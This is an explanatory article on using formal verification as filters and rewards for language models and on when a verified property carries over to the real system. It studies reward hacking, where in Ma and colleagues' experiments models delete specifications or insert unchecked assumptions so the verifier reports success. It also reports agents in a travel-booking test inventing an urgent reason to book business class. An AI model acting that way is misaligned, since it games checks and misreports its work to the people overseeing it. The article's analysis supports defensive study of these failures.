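# Formal specifications as rewards and filters for language models, and whether verified compliance holds outside the checked model

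## What a formal check establishes and what it leaves open

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to decide whether a system meets a precisely written condition. Engineers have long applied it to chips, communication protocols and safety-critical software, and more recently researchers have applied it to the output of language models. The model writes, for instance, a driving plan or a program with its proof, and a separate program, the *checker*, decides whether that output satisfies a *specification*, which is a formula or contract that somebody wrote to stand for what people want. A *formal filter* lets through only the outputs that pass. A *formal reward* is a training score based on the checker's verdict or on the details of a failure, and training on it pushes the model towards outputs that pass.

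Human ratings are slow and expensive, and a test suite covers only the inputs someone thought to include. A proof covers every case, but only within an *environment model*, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. The checker works from this model and the specification, not from the *requirement*, which is what people want of the real system in ordinary terms.

### States, traces and the verdict

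An environment model is usually a *transition system*, which consists of a set of states, a list of which state can follow which, and a label on each state. The label is the set of *atomic propositions* that are true in that state. These are simple statements, such as "pedestrian in front" or "green traffic light", that are true or false at a given moment. With n propositions, there are 2ⁿ possible labels.

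*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the construction with a traffic light. The propositions green, yellow and red give eight possible labels, but only three are kept because this light always shows exactly one colour. Someone then has to supply the transitions, which the checker takes as given. The paper describes a light that goes from red to green to yellow, but it lists transitions from red to yellow and from yellow to green, which is the reverse order. The error is harmless in a toy example, but no step in the checking procedure would catch it. The paper also offers the more cautious option of connecting every state to every other. This makes the environment model an *over-approximation*, which allows every behaviour of the real system (as far as the chosen propositions can describe it) and possibly more, but it requires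 much more computation.

The check tests a *controller*, which picks the actions. Yang and colleagues ask a language model for numbered steps in English and convert them into a finite state automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states, roughly one per step. At each moment the automaton reads the current label, outputs an action (stop, turn left, turn right, go straight, or nothing) and moves to its next internal state.

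The *product automaton* M ⊗ C runs an environment model M and a controller C side by side. Its states are pairs (p, q), where p is a state of M and q is a state of C. It can move from (p, q) to (p′, q′) exactly when M allows the step from p to p′ and C has an action that takes it from q to q′ given the label of p. Its initial states pair C's initial state with every state of M, so it doesn't assume that the environment starts in a state that favours the controller. The labels and actions along one path through the product form a *trace*.

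The verdict of a successful check is

M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ

where Φ is the specification and ⊨ means "satisfies". Read aloud: in every trace that the environment model M permits while the controller C acts in it, Φ holds. "Every" is the strong word here, since it takes in the odd sequences no tester would try. The verdict is still relative to M and to Φ, and a different M or a different Φ can reverse it with no change in the controller or on the road. Yang and colleagues point out one assumption that the product carries with it, namely that every action succeeds. A car that brakes on ice and keeps sliding has no trace in M ⊗ C at all, unless somebody put the ice into M.

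### Rules about time

A specification for a driving plan has to describe sequences, and *temporal logic* provides operators for this. The operator G, also written □, means "always". One of the traffic rules in the 2023 paper is □(¬green traffic light → ¬go straight), which means that at every moment, if the light is not green, the car does not go straight. X means "next". *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) uses it in a rule for an outdoor robot, G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity), which means that whenever the robot observes a pedestrian, it sends no motion command at the following step. F, or ◇, means "eventually". The driving rule □(stop sign → ◇stop) means that after any stop sign, the car stops sooner or later.

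That last formula sets no deadline, so a car that runs the stop sign and parks an hour later satisfies it. The formula allows this because it is a liveness property rather than a safety property, a distinction that Alpern and Schneider (1985) made precise in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A *safety property* forbids some bad thing, and any execution that violates it has a finite beginning, called a *bad prefix*, that no continuation can repair. The rule against going straight without a green light is a safety property. A *liveness property* demands some good thing, and every finite beginning can be continued so that the good thing happens. Another example is the requirement that a program eventually finish. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and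 a liveness property.

The difference between safety and liveness properties matters when comparing a verdict with reality. A finite recording of a robot can show that it broke a safety property but not that it broke a liveness property, because the required event could still happen after the recording ends. Adding a deadline, such as "stop within three steps", turns the liveness property into a safety property, so a recording can show a violation. The simplest safety properties are invariants, which are conditions on single states. As RWTH Aachen's *Safety and Liveness Properties* lecture explains, an invariant holds if its condition is true in every state the system can reach, so a program can check it state by state.

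### Three kinds of checker

A *model checker* takes a transition system and a temporal-logic formula. It searches the states without needing a proof from the user, and either confirms that the formula holds or returns a counterexample, which is a trace that violates it. Yang and colleagues used a model checker called NuSMV. For a right-turn controller, it found a trace in which a car arrives from the left just after the controller has stopped checking for one. The computation required grows quickly with the number of propositions. Their driving system has ten propositions, which allow up to 1,024 labels, and the controller's own states multiply that number.

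A *program verifier* takes in source code and a contract. The contract lists preconditions, which the caller of the code must ensure, and postconditions, which the code must then guarantee. Dafny is a programming language with such a verifier built in. Koenig and Leino, in *Getting Started with Dafny*, teach contracts with the absolute value of a number, which needs no precondition. A short version, with the contract in the second and third lines:

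```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y >= 0
  ensures y == x || y == -x
{ if x < 0 { y := -x; }
  else { y := x; } }
```

The verifier turns the code and contract into *proof obligations*, logical statements that must all be true for the code to meet the contract, and passes them to an automatic solver. In this example, the solver proves them for every integer x. Without the third line, a body that always returns 0 would also pass. When the verifier checks code that calls the method, it ignores the method's body, so the calling code can rely only on what the contract guarantees.

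The verifier lists any obligations it could not prove. An unproved obligation can mean that the code is wrong, or that the code is correct but the solver needs annotations from the programmer to prove it. One such annotation is a loop invariant, a fact that stays true on each pass through a loop. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a verified program into specification, implementation and proof annotations. In its experiments, people provide a fixed specification, and the language model writes either the annotations alone or both the implementation and the annotations.

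A *proof assistant* takes a formal statement and a proof of it, and accepts or rejects the proof. Lean is the best-known current example. Its users can use elaborate automation to find a proof, but the automation must produce a complete proof term for the kernel, a small program that only checks such terms. A bug in the automation can therefore prevent users from getting a proof, but it can't make the kernel accept an invalid one. The manual for Rocq, another proof assistant, calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. The *trusted base* is everything that a proof assumes to be right without proving it, and its size depends on the claim. A proof about a Lean program requires trusting only the kernel, according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, but extending the result to the compiled program's behaviour requires trusting the compiler too.

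Checking a formal proof involves several separate questions, as a recent case from pure mathematics shows. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a certificate the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a day later, goes through four criteria: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. Programs confirmed the last three, with several independent checkers used for the proof's validity. For the first, the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had read the definition.

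### How a verdict trains a language model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt x, one preferred (y₊) and one rejected (y₋). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a replacement for a longer procedure, in which developers first trained a separate reward model on human comparisons and then ran reinforcement learning against it. The shortcut rests on a formula. If π₀ is the language model before training and r the reward, the best language model that does not stray too far from π₀ gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), where β sets how costly straying is. Solving for r expresses the reward through the probabilities themselves, and the one term that is hard to compute cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. So it is enough to minimise

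−log σ( β·log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β·log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting point. Nothing in the formula requires a human judge. In the 2023 driving experiments the preferred answer was the one whose controller satisfied more specifications.

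In *reinforcement learning* the language model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which first appeared in a paper called DeepSeekMath, scores an answer against its siblings. The language model writes G answers to one prompt, and answer i, with reward Rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

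*OR Else* (2026) explains that an answer's advantage is positive if it scores above the group's average and negative if it scores below. With a checker, the reward can be simply 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. If two answers out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25, and each pass gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each fail about −0.6. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every word in an answer according to its advantage, with a limit on how far one update may go. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is why Ma and colleagues compute their reward from the individual failed obligations.

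### From a pass to the real system

Suppose, then, that an output has passed, and somebody concludes that the real system will do what people want. The inference needs these premises:

1. **Coverage.** The environment model covers the real behaviour: whatever the real system can do, in terms of the chosen propositions, is also a trace of the environment model.
2. **Specification.** The specification captures the requirement, so that people would accept any behaviour that satisfies it.
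3. **Checker.** The checker is right, and so is the code around the proof, such as the compiler and the runtime.
4. **Grounding.** The symbols in the check match what sensors report and what actuators do. "Pedestrian" is true when a pedestrian is there, and "stop" stops the car.
5. **Selection.** The process that produced and picked the output has not favoured outputs for which one of the other premises fails.

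Some published guarantees cover part of this list. Yang and colleagues (2023) prove that a controller that passes the check also satisfies the specification in operation, provided the environment model contains every transition that the real system allows. They state that the guarantee lapses without this coverage premise. The theorem applies to the recorded sequence of propositions and actions, so if the camera misses a pedestrian, the record can satisfy every formula while the car does not stop. A theorem in pure mathematics involves no environment to cover and no sensor to ground, so the guarantee depends mainly on whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim and whether the checker is correct.

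Selection can do harm only if at least one of the other four premises sometimes fails. If they hold for most outputs but fail for a few, an output can pass because it is right or because, for example, the specification requires too little in that case. A filter keeps both kinds of output and a reward reinforces both, so the share of bad outputs among those that pass may be larger than a random sample would suggest. Lean's manual recommends similar caution, grouping unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones when it describes how strictly to check a proof.

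People also make a weaker claim about unchecked outputs, that a language model trained on formal rewards will satisfy specifications more often, even on new tasks. This claim is about frequency, so it doesn't establish that any single output complies. In the 2023 driving experiments, the share of specifications that the controllers satisfied rose from 60% to 90%. At 90%, a controller still violates an average of 1.5 of the 15 specifications. Inferring from such a rate that the requirement is met depends on the premises about coverage, specification, checker and grounding, and also on the assumption that the new tasks resemble those used to measure the rate. Running the checker on each new output removes that last assumption, but it requires an environment model and a specification for the new task.

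## Ranking, filtering and rewarding outputs by formal checks

A formal check can filter individual outputs or be used to change the language model that writes them. If the robot receives only plans for which the checker has confirmed M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ, every plan it receives satisfies Φ in the environment model M, even when the language model is bad at writing plans. A bad language model only slows the filter. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, the filter needs 1/p attempts on average, or ten at p = 0.1. Someone also has to decide what the robot does until a plan passes.

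Training raises p but guarantees nothing about the next plan. When developers use a filter to pick the training examples, its guarantee covers those examples but not the plans the trained model writes. Training therefore reduces the computation that filtering requires, but it doesn't replace the filter.

### Ranking plans by the rules they satisfy

The 2023 driving paper by Yang and colleagues is an early example of training on a checker's verdicts. They named their method DPO-AF, short for direct preference optimization via automated feedback, and tried it on Llama2-7B, a small language model from Meta. The process starts with a request for the steps of a driving task. Asked how to turn right at a traffic light, the untrained Llama2-7B answered roughly as follows:

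1. Watch the traffic light.
2. If it turns green, start moving forward.
3. Look left for oncoming traffic.
4. If no traffic is coming from the left, check for pedestrians on the right.
5. If it is safe, turn right.

The model checker, NuSMV, can't process English sentences. Its formulas contain only a fixed vocabulary of propositions and actions, such as "car from left" and "turn right", so the language model gets a second prompt to rewrite its steps in that vocabulary. Step 5 became an instruction to turn right if there is no pedestrian at the right. A parser then cuts the rewritten steps into short phrases, and GLM2FSA, an algorithm from the group's earlier work, builds the controller from them.

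The rewriting changed the plan, so the checker's result applies only to the rewritten version. "If it is safe" could have included another look for cars, but the new wording mentions only pedestrians. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this alignment step can introduce mistakes, and one aim of the training is to make them rarer.

NuSMV then combines the controller with an environment model of the junction and tests 15 traffic rules. The right turn fails this one:

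□((car from left ∨ pedestrian at right) → ¬turn right)

In the counterexample, the controller checks for a car from the left, detects none and moves on to its pedestrian check. The light then turns red and a car arrives from the left. The controller is now at its last step, which checks only for pedestrians, so it turns right in front of the car. A test drive would reveal the fault only if a car arrived in that short interval.

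After training, the model gave a shorter answer: observe the light, check for a car from the left and a pedestrian on the right, and turn right if there is neither. This controller tests both conditions at the moment it turns, and it satisfied all 15 rules.

Yang and colleagues turned the verification results into training data by sampling several answers to each task, checking them all and pairing them up, preferring the answer that satisfied more rules. With m answers per task, each task yields at most m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and the experiments used about 3,000 pairs in total. An answer that satisfies nine rules is preferred to one that satisfies seven, even if neither satisfies them all, so training can start before the language model has written a fully compliant plan. However, some of the answers it learns to prefer still break several rules.

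Counting the rules a plan satisfies also gives every rule the same weight, and the 15 rules overlap. If the rules are read literally, the turn in the counterexample breaks three: the one above, a rule against turning either way when a car comes from the left, and a rule about turning right without a green light. Driving straight at a pedestrian on a green light breaks only one, provided the car stops at some later time. If two plans were otherwise equal, the ranking would favour the one with the pedestrian fault over the one with the right-turn fault. Yang and colleagues don't discuss weights, though the method would allow them.

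The left-turn example has a different problem. Before training, the plan was to wait for the green arrow and then for oncoming traffic to clear. After training, the plan is to turn as soon as the arrow is green. This passes the check because the rules require a gap in oncoming traffic only when the arrow is not green.

During training, the researchers saved a copy of the language model every 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and checked the plans each copy wrote. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to 90% over about 200 epochs, and compliance also rose on driving tasks that were not in the training data. These results measure compliance only inside the environment model. The researchers also ran controllers in Carla, a driving simulator, and recorded which propositions and actions occurred. For each of the five rules they reported, a larger share of recorded runs satisfied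 the rule after training. They also claim that the controllers transfer to real cars, which depends on how well a camera system recognises objects.

When a system has no environment model, recorded runs can replace the model checker in the ranking. This makes the method easier to apply, but it checks only a sample of traces, so it can miss the kind of rare interval in which the right turn failed.

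### Training only on plans that pass

In their 2024 paper on robot planning, Yang and colleagues dropped the ranking and trained only on plans that satisfied every specification. They also changed the language model's output, having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write programs that call functions from a fixed list. Some functions return information about the surroundings, such as `pedestrian_observed()`, and others make the robot act, such as `velocity_publisher()` and `stop()`.

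Each function corresponds to a proposition, so the plan needs no rewriting. A parser turns the program into a syntax tree, which represents its nested structure, and fixed rules convert each branch or loop into a piece of an automaton. The conversion can't handle program structures the rules don't cover, but it uses no language model, which removes one source of error. The environment model is the cautious, fully connected kind.

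GPT-4o-mini wrote two programs for an outdoor robot that had to turn right at an intersection. A model checker tested both against the pedestrian rule, G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity). The first program stopped for a pedestrian and then moved off without checking again, and the model checker found a trace in which it breaks the rule because a second pedestrian arrives after the stop. The second program passed the check.

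An indoor robot showed a similar fault while fetching a backpack. Its specification allowed it to ask for help only when both a person and the backpack were in the room. One program kept asking people for help without checking again for the backpack, which somebody could have taken away by then.

Yang and colleagues collected 100 pairs of a task and a passing program, and fine-tuned the language model to reproduce the program when given the task. This took less than five minutes on one graphics processor. On a separate set of driving tasks, the probability of a compliant program rose by more than 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. But one worked example in the prompt, without training, did equally well. That suggests GPT-4o-mini could already write compliant programs and mostly needed an indication that they were wanted.

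Training only on plans that pass the checks avoids teaching the language model to prefer a faulty plan. But this method requires some passing plans to start with, and the model learns nothing from how failed plans went wrong.

The same paper tries to reduce the work of checking with a theorem about joining programs that have already passed. According to the theorem, if two programs each satisfy a safety property and no handover from one to the other creates a bad prefix, the combined program satisfies the property too. The handover condition is needed because one program may end with a pedestrian in view and the next may begin by moving off.

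The conclusion doesn't follow for every safety property, because the proof treats the second program as if nothing had happened before it. Take the rule "after entering the sickroom, never enter the kitchen". One program goes into the sickroom and returns to the corridor. Another starts in the corridor and goes to the kitchen. Each satisfies the rule alone, and the handover in the corridor is harmless, but running the first and then the second breaks the rule. The theorem holds for rules that look no more than one step ahead, and all the specifications in the paper are of that kind.

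### Checking an agent's actions before they run

Rules that depend on a longer history are common for agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a booking system or a payment service. For example, whether an agent may issue a refund can depend on everything it has done so far. Agents also often can't settle on a plan in advance, because the next step depends on what the tools return.

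A *runtime monitor* deals with this by checking each action just before it runs. It checks only the actual trace, so it doesn't need an environment model to predict the others. It can enforce a safety property by blocking any action that would complete a bad prefix.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a simple language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's banking example, the trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a preset action, or have the language model reconsider.

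The researchers tested the rules on an agent that controls a robot arm, using ten categories of hazardous instruction. Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 78.57% of the instructions in a category. With them, it carried out none in any category, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of these same risks, so the test doesn't show how well the rules would work against others. For example, the rule against pouring water onto a laptop relies on a list of objects that may get wet.

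When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules from a few examples instead, the rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so nearly everything they flagged was hazardous, but they missed about three hazards in ten.

Refusing actions can't make an agent finish its work, and an agent that does nothing breaks no safety rule. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, address this with temporal logic, which according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) has become the dominant specification language for verifying agents. Their running example is a company's travel manual. Employees must check the distance before booking, may not fly less than 500 km, and may book business class only if they have an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. The rule about checking the distance becomes

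¬(book train ∨ book flight) W check distance

where W means "weak until": no booking may happen until the check, or ever if the check never happens. The duty to complete the task is F(successful booking). On an infinite trace this would be a liveness property, which no monitor could enforce by refusing actions. But each interaction here ends when the agent makes a call named `done`, so "eventually" means "before `done`", and the monitor can refuse that call until a booking has succeeded.

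Such a monitor must also avoid dead ends, where every permitted action leads to a violation later. Anand and colleagues turn the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment. The agent moves by calling tools, the environment moves by returning results, and each position records what the rules still require. Solving the game in advance shows which calls would break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable, and which would bring the agent closer to fulfilling its duties. When the monitor blocks a call, it can then suggest one that complies. Without such help, agents in the travel example often invented an urgent reason to book business class, or never booked anything.

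In this system, one group of language-model agents translates the manual into formulas and checks them against test traces. Anand and colleagues say that agreement on those traces is some evidence for the translation but doesn't prove that it captures every requirement. During the task, another language model reads the user's request and the tool outputs and marks which propositions are true. If it wrongly records an urgent reason, the monitor will allow the business-class ticket.

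*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a monitor with a proof about the whole plan for tasks such as airline customer service. The agent writes a branching plan, and Dafny checks it before any tool runs. Dafny has to prove that every call satisfies the tool's precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the company's policy. The environment model consists mainly of the tools' contracts, which describe what each tool guarantees to return.

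In one example, the plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the past 24 hours. Dafny rejects the plan because the policy also requires checking that no flight on the reservation has been flown. Another rule requires the refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent can't make it up.

He and colleagues give two reasons for adding a monitor to a verified plan. Dafny may fail to prove some rules within the permitted number of repairs, and the agent may depart from the plan during execution. The monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent then uses the plan to find another way to continue. The monitor also compares each tool's result with the tool's contract and aborts the task if they don't match, because the proof about the plan relied on that contract. This comparison in effect tests the coverage premise during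 execution, but only for the calls the agent makes.

Across 207 tasks and four language models, the system obeyed the rules in 100% of cases, compared with at most 93% for the alternatives. The 100% follows almost directly from the design, since the monitor enforces the same rules that define compliance. The increase in task success, between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative, is more informative. As in Anand and colleagues' system, a language model drafted the specifications, but here people checked them against the policy clause by clause.

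### Rewarding partial proofs

A pass-or-fail verdict is enough to filter outputs, but it is a poor training signal when nearly every attempt fails. Ma and colleagues instead reward a program for the share of its proof obligations that the verifier can prove.

The language model works in episodes of up to 20 turns. It can run the verifier, read the errors, revise its program and submit it more than once, and only the best score in the episode counts. Ma and colleagues call the task *annotation repair* when the model writes only the annotations and *code generation* when it also writes the code.

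The reward sorts obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as staying within the bounds of an array), loop invariants and termination. Let N be the number of obligations that the task sets in a category, and e the number of failures that the verifier reports there. The share proved is

r = max(0, N − e) / N

and the *obligation ratio* Ω is the weighted average of these shares, with a weight w for each category:

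Ω = Σ w·r / Σ w

The sums leave out categories in which the task has no obligations. In annotation repair, loop invariants have a weight of 1.0, postconditions 0.5 and the rest 0.25. Suppose a task has four invariant obligations and two postconditions, and a submission fails one of each. Then Ω = (1.0 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.67. For code generation, postconditions have the largest weight because they specify the code's purpose. With equal weights, a program could score well by satisfying many easy obligations while leaving the hard one unproved.

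Ma and colleagues fix each N before the episode starts. If they counted the obligations in the submitted program instead, the language model could raise its score by adding easy ones. For example, the loop invariant `true` holds on every pass through any loop, so proving it establishes nothing about the program.

Annotation repair also uses *hidden probes*, which are annotations from a known correct proof that the language model never sees. The environment inserts each probe into the submission as a separate assertion, and the verifier tries to prove it from the language model's own annotations. If the verifier succeeds, the submission has established an intermediate fact that the full proof needs.

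Inserting a probe as another loop invariant would spoil the measurement, because the verifier could assume the probe at the start of a pass through the loop when proving that it still holds at the end. Ma and colleagues also discard any probe that the verifier can prove without annotations. On DafnyBench, a collection of programs with human-written specifications and proofs, this removed about two thirds of the probes and left most tasks with none.

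A verifier can report success for a program that doesn't do what the task asked. The language model might weaken the specification, or insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. An *integrity audit* looks for both. Its specification check compares the submitted specification with the original, clause by clause, and ignores harmless differences such as layout. Its proof check searches for constructs that tell the verifier to accept something unproved. The complete score is

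s = Ω − 1.0·[audit failed] − 3.0·[proof check failed] + 2.0·[verified and audit passed]

where each bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Ma and colleagues published logs of whole episodes, and the scores below come from two of them.

| Submission | Verifier reports success | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest partial proof | No | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Specification removed | Yes | 0.4 − 1.0 | −0.6 |
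| Full proof | Yes | 1.0 + 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Unchecked assumption | Yes | 1.0 − 1.0 − 3.0 | −3.0 |

The submission with the specification removed was an almost empty program, the extreme case of a weakened specification. A reward based on the verifier alone would have given it full marks. This score ranks it below the honest partial proof, which is what Ma and colleagues mean by saying that the audit outranks the verifier. An episode with no submission gets −1.5, which is worse than an honest failure but better than an unchecked assumption.

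The bonus of 2.0 is necessary because Ω can reach 1 without a complete proof. In another episode, successive submissions scored 0.33, 0.67, 1.0 and 3.0. The third failed on an assertion that the language model had added itself, which was not among the fixed obligations. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the first three would all have scored zero.

The audit's specification check is stronger than its proof check. It compares the specification with the original, so it can detect any change. The proof check searches for a list of known constructs and can miss any that aren't on the list. At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the size of the language model. For the largest model, the rate fell to near zero, which shows that training suppressed the shortcuts that the audit can detect. An episode keeps its best score, so a rejected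 shortcut doesn't lower the score if the language model submits something better in the same episode.

The contract in the episode with the unchecked assumption was also impossible to satisfy, so no honest submission could have earned the bonus. It required a whole number whose square lies strictly between x and y whenever y exceeds x by more than 2, but no such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8.

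A formal check can sometimes catch impossible tasks before an agent works on them. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) uses language models to translate a coding task's description and its tests into Lean separately, then tries to prove in Lean that no program can satisfy both. The researchers altered the tests of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark drawn from real software projects, to contradict the task descriptions. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the system proved a conflict in 51.1% of these tasks. Each proof applies to the Lean translations, which may misstate the original task. The researchers inspected 60 translations by hand and judged 52 faithful.

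Ma and colleagues tested their reward by evaluating models on programs held out of training. Before training, their largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, produced code that passed both the verifier and the audit on 66.1% of the DafnyBench code-generation tasks. Training with their reward raised this to 93.5%, while a pass-or-fail reward, with the same environment and amount of training, raised it to only 71.0%. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own solutions lowered it to 53.2%, perhaps because finished proofs don't show how to recover from a failed attempt.

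The test set had 124 programs, so the gap between the two rewards is 28 programs. For every method, the paper reports the version that did best on this test set, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. But the choice of version is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. On annotation repair, the graded reward reached 76.7% and the pass-or-fail reward 75.2%, only two programs apart. The graded reward therefore seems to matter most when the language model has to get both the code and the proof right.

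Part of the 93.5% comes from a second language model, which Ma and colleagues had trained to repair annotations and then left unchanged. It rewrites the annotations in each submission, and the episode keeps the better of the two versions. Without this helper, the rate was 88.7%. The pass-or-fail run also had a helper, which was trained with a pass-or-fail reward. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 verified 97.6% of the same tasks without any of this training.

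SWE-Proof, the harder benchmark in the paper, uses specifications that describe changes to widely used Python projects and are about seven times as long. Its pass rate rose from 56.3% to 100% on code generation and from 3.1% to 68.8% on annotation repair. Because almost no repairs passed at the start, nearly all of the early training signal for that task came from partial credit.

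## When a property of the environment model holds of the real system

Every filter and reward described so far checks outputs against an environment model, so a pass is useful on the road only if real traffic behaves in ways the model allows. Computer scientists have long known the exact condition under which a verdict about a model also holds for the real system. The condition is short, but finding out whether a given model meets it is harder.

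### Why a pass carries over

Treat the real system as a transition system R with the same propositions as the environment model M. R has far more states, because it includes every position, speed and patch of ice. A function h sends each real state s to the state h(s) that stands for it in M, and s and h(s) have the same label. According to Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, M approximates R if two conditions hold:

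1. If R can start in s, then M can start in h(s).
2. If R can move from s to s′, then M can move from h(s) to h(s′).

The proof follows one real run, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. By the first condition, M can start in h(s₀). By the second, M can move from h(s₀) to h(s₁), from there to h(s₂), and so on for every later step. M therefore has a run that matches the real one state by state. The labels match too, so the two runs produce the same trace. Since this works for any real run, every real trace is also a modelled trace. A specification Φ amounts to a set of permitted traces, and M ⊨ Φ means that all of M's traces belong to that set. So

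Traces(R) ⊆ Traces(M) ⊆ Φ

and the real system satisfies Φ. Adding a controller C doesn't disturb the argument. C reads only labels, so it can respond to the real run exactly as it responds to the modelled one, and M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ implies R ⊗ C ⊨ Φ.

Clarke and colleagues used this result to shrink large circuits, including one with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states, until a checker could search them. Their R was a program, and they derived M from its text by a procedure they had proved never drops a behaviour. When R is a road junction, there is no program text to derive M from, so the two conditions become a factual claim about the junction that the checker cannot test.

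Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, prove that trace inclusion is also necessary if every property is to carry over. If R has even one trace that M lacks, the property "the trace is one of M's traces" holds in M and fails in R. The traces missing from M may still satisfy a particular rule, but the checker never examined them, so its verdict is no evidence that they do.

The inclusion supports only claims about all traces. Suppose a checker finds some path in M on which a robot reaches its charging station. The real building may not allow that path, for instance because it goes through a door that is always locked. Clarke and colleagues therefore limit their theorem to formulas about all paths. Their example is deadlock, where a system gets stuck. Finding a way forward from every state of M doesn't rule out deadlock in R, so the engineer has to prove the stronger claim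 that every path makes progress. One of the three adds in a footnote that engineers should want the stronger claim anyway, because it means the system will do something useful, not just that it might.

A property that fails in the model M may still hold in the real system R, because the counterexample may be a trace that R can't produce. A rejected plan may therefore be good.

Liveness properties carry over when they hold on every path, but extra traces in M make them hard to prove. If M allows a traffic light to stay red forever, a car that obeys the light might never cross. Engineers therefore add a *fairness assumption*, for example that the light turns green again and again. This assumption removes traces from M, and no finite recording could show that removing them was wrong.

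### A traffic light in reverse

The traffic light whose transitions Yang and colleagues listed in reverse in their 2023 paper shows how a small gap can change a verdict. Take two cars, each of which needs one more step to clear the junction after the step in which it enters. One enters on yellow and the other on green. The rule is

□¬(in junction ∧ red)

so a car must never be in the junction while the light is red.

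In the listed transitions, green follows yellow, so the car that enters on yellow is in the junction on yellow and then on green, and it passes the check. At a real light, red follows yellow, so the same car is in the junction on red. The car that enters on green is safe at a real light, where yellow comes next, but the check rejects it because the listed transitions put red after green.

| Transitions in the environment model | Car enters on yellow | Car enters on green |
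|---|---|---|
| As listed: green, red, yellow, green | Passes | Fails |
| As at a real light: red, green, yellow, red | Fails | Passes |
| Every transition allowed | Fails | Fails |

If developers used the listed transitions to rank plans by this rule, they would prefer the plan in which the car enters on yellow, and the training would teach the language model to write plans that leave the car in the junction on red.

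The last row is the cautious option, an over-approximation. It rejects the dangerous car but also the safe one, because M now allows green to change straight to red. This false rejection wastes a good plan, but a false acceptance can cause a crash.

A fully connected environment model, which allows every transition, works well for rules that connect an action to what the controller has just observed. Yang and colleagues could therefore use one in their 2024 robot experiments, where the robot had to hold still after seeing a pedestrian. Such a model works badly for rules about where the car will be when the next label arrives, because if anything can happen next, the car obeys the junction rule only by staying out of the junction or crossing it within a single step.

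The usual response to a false rejection is to refine the environment model. In *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, Grumberg (2022) describes this as replacing a coarse abstraction with a more precise one. Here, someone would look at the counterexample, decide that no working light goes from green to red, and delete that transition. The safe car then passes if M also rules out impossible labels, such as green and red together. Each deletion is a new claim about the world, in this case that the light never fails in that way.

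Correcting the order of the colours is not enough, because none of the listed transitions goes from a colour to itself, so the colour must change at every step of M. A controller that reads its camera ten times a second will read green followed by green, which is not a trace of M in either order. A better environment model lets each colour persist for any number of steps. In that model, the car that enters on green still passes and the car that enters on yellow still fails.

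Actions raise the same timing problem. A right turn that may take one step in the product automaton can take several seconds on the street. If another car appears from the left halfway through, the real car is still turning and breaks the rule against making a right turn in front of it, while the controller in the product automaton has already moved to its next state.

For the ten driving propositions, the cautious option needs 1,024 states and 1,024², or about a million, transitions. A controller with five internal states raises this to 5,120 states and about five million transitions. This is small for a model checker, since Baier and Katoen put the limit for listing states one by one at 10⁸ to 10⁹ in 2008. The main obstacle is growth, because each new proposition doubles the number of states and quadruples the number of transitions. With 20 propositions, M has about a million states and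 a trillion transitions. Symbolic checkers can often avoid listing them because they store the transitions as a formula, which is simply "true" when every transition is allowed.

The ten propositions cover three signals, cars from three directions, pedestrians in three positions and a stop sign, but none represents a cyclist. When a cyclist rides into the junction, the real trace has the same ten values as it would for an empty road. A fully connected M contains that trace, so the coverage premise holds and the theorem applies, yet the car can hit the cyclist without violating any formula. Adding transitions to M can't fix this, because R and M share a vocabulary that has no proposition for cyclists.

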